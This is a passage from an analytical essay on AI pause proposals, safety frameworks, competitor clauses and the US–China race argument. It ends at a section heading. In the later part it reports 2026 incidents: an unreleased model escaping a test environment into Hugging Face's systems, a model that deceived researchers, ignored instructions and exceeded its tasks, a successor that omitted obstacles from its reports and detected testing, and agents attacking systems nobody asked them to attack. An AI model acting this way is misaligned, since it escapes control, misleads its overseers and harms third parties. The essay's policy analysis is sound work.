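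## The 2023 pause letter: first too early, then too late

Unlike the weapons decisions described above, which governments made, the best-known early proposal to slow AI came from a nonprofit with no authority over anyone. In its March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors." If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." Other AI research could continue.

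The letter became news on March 29, when more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, also signed, as his institute announced (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*). The total later passed 30,000. But the leading labs did not pause, and no government made them.

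The 2023 pause letter proposed coordinated restraint, so "if we stop, the others will win" did not answer it. An objection about timing was more relevant. People have since argued both that a pause in 2023 was too early, because the models were too weak for it to be useful, and that a pause now is too late, because rivals are too close together for it to be safe.

### Unripe time

People who object to a proposal's timing can avoid saying whether the proposal itself is right. Cornford (1908) called this the Principle of Unripe Time in *Microcosmographia Academica*, a satirical guide to university politics. The principle is that people should not act now on what they think is right, because the time for it has not yet come. He compared time to the medlar, a fruit that "has a trick of going rotten before it is ripe."

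Cornford was mocking people who never say when the time will be ripe. An objection about timing is not self-sealing if the person making it names a sign in advance and changes position when it appears. Shortly before the letter, OpenAI came close to naming such a sign. It wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute quoted this and replied, "That point is now." OpenAI's sentence gave no way to tell whether the institute was right.

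In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) changes his position and argues for slowing AI now, but he says that the idea "made little sense" in 2023. He judges a slowdown by what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so studying their dangers was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers current models an excellent source of insight into what can go wrong. He also cites two developments in 2026: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

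These are facts about the world, and Amodei's conclusion changed with them. But he applies the test to 2023 in hindsight, and announcing a condition after it has been met is weaker evidence of an open mind than announcing it beforehand. A pause in 2023 would also have partly passed the test. The institute wanted time to set up new regulators, a system for tracking large amounts of computing power, and rules on who pays when AI does harm. None of that work requires a model worth experimenting on, and Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down. A better criticism of the letter is that six months was too short for most of that work.

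Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as saying that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This condition depends on what Anthropic believes, so outsiders can't check it as they could check a test result.

### Too late for whom?

People who say it is too late to pause usually point to how small the leading developer's lead is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. A developer that paused alone would soon fall behind. Amodei gave similar figures in November 2026, writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym,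 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

A short lead is a good reason for a developer not to pause alone for long, but a much weaker objection to an agreement. Bostrom thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers were idle. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for an international deal because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's short lead over China would allow.

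The early and late forms of the timing objection can both be correct. Suppose a unilateral pause is useful only once models are advanced enough to learn from, and safe only while the leader is at least a year ahead. If models reach that level in 2025 and the lead falls below a year in 2026, the leader has about a year in which to pause. If the lead falls below a year before models reach that level, no time is right. Someone who expects this should object to unilateral pauses at any date, instead of asking people to wait.

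The two objections may also come from different people. One group may oppose a pause in 2023 and another in 2026, each for a clear reason that evidence could overturn. The proposal then fails every year even though nobody has argued badly. To find out, we would have to ask the people who said "too early" what they were waiting for and whether it has happened.

### Overhang

Some critics thought a pause would do harm whenever it came. In an online debate in September 2023, Nora Belrose, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that it would make a sudden jump in AI more likely. The mechanism is called overhang:

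1. A pause stops developers from training more powerful models.
2. Chips keep getting cheaper and faster, and researchers keep finding more efficient methods.
3. The pause ends, and developers use all these improvements at once.
4. AI advances in a jump, so people have less time to find and correct the faults of each generation before the next arrives.

Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar could buy had doubled every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause, but only about 15% during the letter's minimum of six months. Cheaper chips alone would therefore have created little overhang in those six months, though better methods and larger budgets would have added more.

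The harm from an overhang depends on how completely AI catches up after the pause. Suppose AI normally gains one level a year and becomes dangerous at level six, and a five-year pause begins at level zero. If AI catches up fully within a year of the pause ending, it becomes dangerous at the end of year six, just as it would have without a pause, but people get only one year with the intermediate systems instead of six. If AI resumes at its old speed, it becomes dangerous at the end of year eleven, and people gain five years to prepare.

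In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for this kind of catch-up, in which an outside cause pauses a steady trend and rapid growth then brings progress back to the old trend. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the war. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and after a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

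The evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests, because outside events have seldom halted a technology and then let it resume without restrictions. AI Impacts also gives reasons to expect little overhang. Investors and talented people leave a field when a government bans it, and chips would improve more slowly if AI companies bought fewer of them. Bans are also rarely lifted completely. In 1975, for example, scientists ended a temporary halt to some genetic engineering experiments but replaced it with strict guidelines. This last reason does little to help advocates of a short pause, since many critics oppose a pause because they expect it to become permanent.

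Researchers could measure an overhang as it grew. Each year of a pause, they could estimate the cost of training a model as good as the best existing one, using chip prices and the efficiency of methods tested on smaller models. If the cost kept falling, unused progress would be accumulating. After the pause, they could check whether AI improved faster than before and whether it returned to its old trend. Regulators could also use the yearly estimates to lift the limits in steps. Belrose agrees that ending a pause gradually would reduce the overhang, but doubts that politicians would manage it.

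### Belrose's other arguments, and Shah's

Belrose also argued that a pause would damage safety research by confining it to models no stronger than GPT-4. She wrote that before 2020 researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and that their theories turned out to be of little use. Amodei makes much the same point with his comparison to bacteria, but he includes a threshold, which he thinks current models have passed. Belrose's argument would apply at any date, since a pause always confines researchers to existing models. One way to test her argument would be to check whether researchers still make important discoveries with a model two years after its release.

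She expected a pause in Western countries to push research into illegal labs and less careful countries. She also opposed a perfectly enforced global pause, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny too likely. She therefore rejects a pause whether or not anyone can enforce it. That is legitimate as long as she defends each objection separately. The objection about tyranny requires evidence that enforcement would take something close to a world government. Enforcing the 1963 test ban did not, though AI training may be harder to observe from abroad than a nuclear explosion in the air.

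Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a shorter version of the backfire objection in the discussion of Grace's essay. He expected overhang from both computing power and algorithms, and he thought efforts to slow AI would slow careful developers most. Public pressure might lead to limits on companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not on companies that describe the same work as building powerful tools. People can check for this problem by reading the proposed rule. A limit on computing power applies whatever a company calls its product, although Belrose expects labs to find loopholes in technical definitions too.

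### The price of delay

A delay has downsides even if nothing backfires. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 31 million in six months, and advanced AI might eventually prevent many such deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Bostrom's 2026 paper weighs these deaths against the risk of extinction, counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. If it goes well, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more expected years of life when

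(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence raised the average only to 60 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

In practice there is usually a third option, which is to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk today and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces it. Let *m* be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *n* the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to wait, in years, is

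(1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) / (m − n)]

or zero if the result is negative. The table gives some waiting times calculated from this formula. A 10% reduction means that a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year.

| Risk today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
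| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if research is very fast. When the risk is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers first have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. On that assumption, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years at that stage, and sometimes to hurry to reach it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If developers can also run safety tests, they should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance.

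Anyone can check and dispute this case against long delays. It can even support a longer pause than the 2023 letter requested. Someone who puts the risk at 50%, and thinks research removes a tenth of it each year, should want to wait more than nine years. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and notes that he found in a 2003 paper that very long delays could be best for them if the delays lowered the risk of extinction.

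Bostrom's advice to pause late is also hard to put into practice. He deliberately leaves AGI undefined, which is reasonable in a model, but a real policy would need a test for it. Without one, developers could describe each new system as not quite AGI and carry on. And if the leading developers are only months apart when the time comes, none of them could pause alone for long without being overtaken, so the pause may no longer be workable by the time it is due.

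Bostrom also lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is that a pause comes too early and people refuse to pause again when it would help. Another is that a short pause turns into a permanent ban. Cornford joked that opponents attack every measure both for blocking a bigger reform and for making one unavoidable. Both of Bostrom's dangers may be real, but he does not estimate how likely either is, so his list isn't enough to determine whether a particular pause would do more harm than good.

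### What would justify resuming

Advocates of slowing down should be able to say what would persuade them to go ahead. The 2023 letter set a minimum length for the pause and a general standard of safety, but did not say who would decide whether developers had met it. The institute's next major statement asks for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it: strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep the technology under control. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's release on October 22, 2025. Bengio and Wozniak signed this statement too.

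The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (2026), includes signatories' reasons, not all of which fit the statement. The AI researcher Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense," only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power we could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, no safety research could satisfy the statement's first condition, and the statement amounts to a permanent ban. But the press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which leaves open whether people could control it.

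Even on Russell's reading, an opponent of superintelligence could always call the existing agreement too narrow, because nobody has said what share of scientists makes a broad consensus. Naming a survey and a threshold in advance would prevent that. Bengio sets a stricter standard, which few useful tools of any kind could meet. He wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people," even when someone misuses them.

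Public support is easier to measure, but advocates can overstate it too. In the institute's own poll of Americans, 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence." He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo as opposing a race.

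Other advocates are open to resuming but leave it out of their proposals. Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, though they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Lifland specifies one way a pause could end. He wants to pause now and negotiate with China, and would resume, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. This condition depends on China's behavior rather than on any safety result, but it could be met.

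Even a pause with a condition for resuming may never end. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. The people in charge of a pause could think "not today" each time the end date came, without anyone having decided on a permanent ban. The same habit can keep a pause from ever starting, which is what Cornford was mocking.

Advocates should also say what they would conclude from years without a disaster. Suppose one forecaster in 2023 gave a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2026 and another gave 1%. An observer who initially thought them equally likely to be right should favor the second by about two to one if the period passes without a catastrophe. The 2023 letter gave neither a date nor a probability, so the quiet years since then are little evidence against it. A warning with both would have been easier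 to refute, and its authors would have earned more credibility if it had held up.

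## Building AI in order to influence how it is built

Some of the people who feared advanced AI most responded by founding companies to build it. They acted on the influence objection, expecting the good they did by influencing how AI is built to outweigh the harm of building it. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so we can now compare that expectation with what happened.

### "Someone other than Google"

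On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints it. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has a longer text that includes Altman's plan for a "Manhattan Project for AI," which would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would be paid like startup employees. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015.

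Altman's email skips two steps, though it would be unfair to treat a late-evening email as a complete argument. He asked whether anyone could stop AI altogether, but even if no one can, it may still be possible to slow it down. He also didn't address displacement, or how finishing first would keep Google from building its own AI.

Google is still one of the leading AI developers, and OpenAI found it hard to stay as different from Google as Altman had planned. According to Fortune (2024), the nonprofit received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors, while Musk was telling its leaders that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it." In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money on that scale. A newcomer that intends to behave better than its rivals still has to pay for the same chips and researchers, and the investors who provide the money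 expect a return.

### The Race to the Top

Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain and then became vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 (The Singju Post, 2025). He left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates the case for doing so, arguing that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that a careful company can improve them for the whole industry.

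He calls this the "Race to the Top", and says that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. This makes it a different argument from Altman's. Altman needed to get there before Google, whereas Amodei needs Google and OpenAI to copy him. His essay contains at least three claims that people can check:

1. Other companies adopt safety practices once one company has shown that they work.
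2. Job candidates and customers prefer companies with good practices, so rivals have to match them.
3. Governments and the public oversee AI better when a developer publishes detailed analyses of its risks.

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

The terms used earlier for the replacement objection show how much influence the strategy requires. Suppose that without Anthropic, the other developers would together carry a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, and that Anthropic displaces none of them and adds 5% through its own systems. To keep the total risk from rising, it has to remove a quarter of the others' risk. If its presence also speeds them up, so that their risk would otherwise rise to 23%, it has to remove about 35% of that. These numbers are invented, and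 Amodei would presumably put Anthropic's own risk much lower. But a company that displaces nobody has to make its rivals considerably safer to offset the danger it adds.

### Do rivals copy safety practices?

The best evidence that AI developers influence how others build AI is the spread of published safety frameworks. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the precautions each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next capability level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such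 policies.

Lawmakers then made some of this compulsory in California, New York and the European Union, which now expect frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI considers the companies' voluntary frameworks a foundation for those rules. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. A legal requirement still applies if the company that inspired it loses interest or falls behind.

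Anthropic shares the credit with outsiders, however. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and trains no frontier models of its own, says that it introduced the concept in 2023, before any company had tried it. Governments also pushed for such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. This history weakens the premise that those who abstain have almost no influence, since an outside group had the idea and other outsiders got most of the industry to promise to adopt it. But before that promise, a company had to show that it could operate under such a policy, which METR could not have done by itself.

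It also matters what rivals copied. Filters that block requests for help with biological weapons take more work than publishing a framework, and Anthropic says some companies have introduced filters similar to its own. Its review of its own policy was less encouraging about harder measures. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. Instead it was in a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

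### Talent, customers and governments

Amodei's evidence about talent comes from recruiting. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail."

This mechanism is plausible, and strong if it works, because companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the only evidence for it comes from the head of the company that benefits, and he doesn't say which practices the others adopted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly because Anthropic hires people who fit its culture. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Anthropic could settle much of this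 by publishing a list of practices, with the dates when candidates began to mention them and when rivals adopted them.

There is less evidence about customers. Amodei says only that a similar effect sometimes occurs with them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical essay on Amodei's proposals, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic has been beating OpenAI commercially and had two profitable quarters in a row. So caution has not ruined the company, but customers may be choosing it for its models rather than its caution. A better test would be how many customers leave a developer after a serious safety failure, and where they go.

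In its own review, Anthropic counted the new state and European laws as a success, but in February 2026 it wrote that federal discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction" and that politicians had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Amodei reports more progress by November, when the White House had backed steps similar to Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators in AI companies.

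Karpf objects that it can be bad when governments listen to leading companies. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that everything Amodei proposes would benefit Anthropic, which already does most of the testing Amodei wants the law to require. The proposals could still be good, since a good rule will often suit the companies that already follow it. But when a government adopts a leading company's proposal, that is weak evidence that the company's influence made anyone safer. The evidence would be stronger if a company used its access to win a rule that hurt its own business more than its rivals'.

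### Each founding added a competitor

Altman created OpenAI because he wanted an alternative to Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and created Anthropic. Musk broke with OpenAI and later founded xAI. In a 2024 post that Fortune quotes, OpenAI's remaining founders complained that Musk had "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us." Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the post, left that May and soon started another company, Safe Superintelligence. In 2015, people worried about the field because Google dominated it. It now has several well-funded developers, some of them founded by people who considered the existing ones unsafe.

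In Armstrong's model, adding a team of the same kind usually made the race more dangerous. The new companies may differ from the existing ones, and some of the money and talent would have gone into AI anyway. We can't know how fast Google would have moved without OpenAI. But many people think OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 made Google hurry, and Amodei himself accepts that a leader speeds up the field.

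Mowshowitz says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws other companies into both races. Whether that is a good trade depends on how safe "the top" is, and he thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low.

He also points out that a company can run the Race to the Top from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. The influence objection is therefore a better argument for having a frontier company than for having the most advanced one. Publishing safety methods, attracting researchers and sharing risk analyses don't obviously require a lead. A developer that deliberately stayed a few months behind might keep most of its influence while putting less pressure on the others. It would lose some ability to study the newest dangers, and perhaps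 some attention from politicians. The case for leading depends on how much it would lose, which can't be determined from Amodei's remark.

### Competitor clauses

A company that hopes to raise its rivals' safety standards also has to decide what to do if they don't follow. Many safety policies include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its commitments if its rivals do not match them. The reasoning resembles the replacement objection. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, a company that withholds a similar model may lose business without making anyone much safer.

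OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, contains a detailed clause. It applies if another developer creates or releases a system with dangerous capabilities in an area that OpenAI tracks, such as biology or hacking, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in that area, on several conditions. It must:

- rigorously confirm that this has happened;
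- judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announce the change publicly;
- stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" in such a case. The conditions address part of that criticism, but another provision in the framework has no such conditions. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, they consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. If several rivals were careless, the advisers could accept weaker safeguards without invoking the competitor clause.

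The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it included none of OpenAI's conditions.

Anthropic changed its policy more thoroughly in February 2026. It says it had previously promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. However, a footnote in the 2024 version reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the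 developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that it hadn't made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change besides the ambiguous test results. The political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. One example was security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, which a RAND report had called "currently not possible."

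Anthropic replaced its earlier commitment to pause with three promises that depend on its competitors. The table lists them and the case they don't cover. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
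| Strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one is careless or its safety is unknown | Nothing specific |

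Anthropic's promises don't cover the case in which a careless rival forces others to speed up. Anthropic wrote that this case "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the promises, so the policy allows a pause in this case but doesn't require one.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ most when a company is unsure what a rival is doing. OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards in place unless it confirms that a rival acted without them. Anthropic's first two promises require it to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, so it doesn't have to delay when it is unsure. Companies keep most of their safety work private, so this uncertainty will be common, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

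### How two careful companies can lower their standards

Suppose that companies A and B both rate their own safeguards at 10 and want to stay there. Each has a clause that lets it drop to one point above its rival if the rival's safeguards are weaker. If each could see the other's safeguards perfectly, neither would lower its own. But each sees only what the other publishes, so it underrates the other by two points.

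| Who adjusts | Rival's real level | Level it believes | Its new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| A | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6 |

After two rounds the companies are at 7 and 6, and nothing in the rule stops them from falling further. Neither has broken its policy, and at every step the company that adjusts sincerely believes it is still the more careful one. Both are now cutting corners, so each has growing evidence that its rival is doing so.

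Both companies are already following the rule of staying more protective than the rival, so that rule does not prevent this. Requiring proof that the rival lowered its safeguards first would prevent it. A would have to confirm that B's safeguards had fallen to 8, and it couldn't, because they were still at 10. It would also help if A had to announce publicly that it was lowering its standards because B's were weak, since B could then publish evidence of the safeguards A had missed.

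OpenAI's condition about overall risk helps only if the company compares each new level with the one it started from. A drop from 10 to 9 may not meaningfully increase the risk, and a drop from 9 to 8 may not either, so a company that compares each level only with the one before could approve every drop.

The danger with promises like Anthropic's is that companies never start being careful. Suppose two companies are level and both have made the second promise in the table. If each can already show that it has contained the risk, each obliges the other to match or exceed its standards, so standards can even rise. If neither can show this, neither is bound by its promise. Both outcomes can last, as in the stag hunt. One company can move the pair from the bad outcome to the good one by proving its safety first, so Anthropic's promises give its rivals a reason to make their precautions visible.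 But the second promise requires evidence about every competitor at this level, so with five companies, a single careless or secretive one releases the rest from their promises.

The premise of these clauses can also be self-fulfilling. When a company announces that it may not hold back if others are careless, its rivals learn that they can't count on it to hold back. A hesitant rival then has less reason to slow down.

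### What restraint has cost

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is some evidence of how much a developer loses when it holds back alone. That summer, one of its unreleased models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, also disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have reached its "critical" threshold for hacking.

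Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI responded to the breach by pausing about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release and putting its largest training run on hold. It also began monitoring its most capable models during training, which takes about 20% more computing power, and decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. It still released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

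A successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on September 28 OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

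OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the company's own tests, it behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. The system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, also recorded more signs that it detected when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

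Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra left OpenAI without a new top model for a month or two, during which its customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on November 30, says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt the company competitively. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But OpenAI held back alone and was still at the frontier afterwards, which is evidence against the claim that a developer that stops for any length of time loses its place there and its influence over how AI is built.

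The evidence covers only short delays. A company that paused for a year could fall behind its competitors when the leading companies are a few months apart. Shelving the model was also partly good business, because few customers want an agent that deceives them and opens apps without permission. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people, because shelving it might be much more expensive for OpenAI.

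In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next big training run, although none of the three promises in its policy required it to. A competitor clause therefore sets a minimum, and a company's leaders can choose to do more. But people outside the company can't rely on that choice the way they could have relied on the original commitment to pause.

### What would count as failure

Amodei writes that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy." He measures the strategy against a world in which Anthropic doesn't exist, which nobody can observe. He can credit Anthropic's example if rivals adopt a safety practice, or say that the industry needs a careful company even more if they race ahead carelessly. Someone who argued both would reach the same conclusion from opposite facts, which would make the influence objection self-sealing.

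In its 2026 review, Anthropic said plainly that some of its hopes for the Responsible Scaling Policy had failed, and named them. Most companies are less candid about their own strategy. But Anthropic responded by loosening the policy, and it did not consider in the review whether the failures were also a reason to stop building frontier models.

Two companies have named conditions under which they would stop, but neither condition is about their influence over other companies. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic could lose all its influence and still believe that safe AI was possible. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with good values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. That promise would not apply if OpenAI's presence were making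 every rival more reckless, because it requires a careful rival.

No company appears to have said publicly what would show that staying at the frontier had failed as a way of making AI safer. Several findings would be good candidates:

- Rivals copy cheap practices, such as publishing a framework, but after two years none has copied an expensive one.
- The company relaxes its own commitments to match its rivals more often than they tighten theirs to match it.
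- Rivals bring their releases forward whenever the company launches a more capable model, and cut their testing to do so.
- Governments adopt the company's proposals only where they cost it nothing.

Outsiders could check most of these from published policies, release dates and laws. The second is already an open question for Anthropic, which gave up its commitment to pause partly because it expected rivals not to make a similar one. A company that wanted the influence objection to count as a good reason could choose one or two of these findings, set a date, and say what it would do if they turned out to be true. Instead of shutting down, it could stop trying to lead and see how much influence it kept from a few months behind.

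## "China will not stop": what is known about the rival

When Americans say that someone worse will build AI anyway, they usually mean China. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance asked whether China would pause if the United States did. If not, he said, we could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes him along with senators of both parties who warned against losing to China. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 opens with the same idea, describing America as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

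The full argument has five premises:

1. China is trying to build superintelligence.
2. It is close enough to overtake the United States.
3. It would not slow down if the United States did.
4. If it agreed to slow down and cheated, nobody could detect the breach.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of racing.
6. So the United States should not slow down.

Which premises matter depends on the proposal. Someone arguing against an American pause doesn't need the fourth, because China would have made no promise to break. The third premise has to change if the proposal is a mutual slowdown, because China might ignore an American example but still agree to slow down in exchange for the United States doing the same. Similarly, nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted a mutual ban on the hydrogen bomb. The first premise helps but isn't essential, since a country that only wanted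 better drones and factories could still take the lead.

### What China is trying to build

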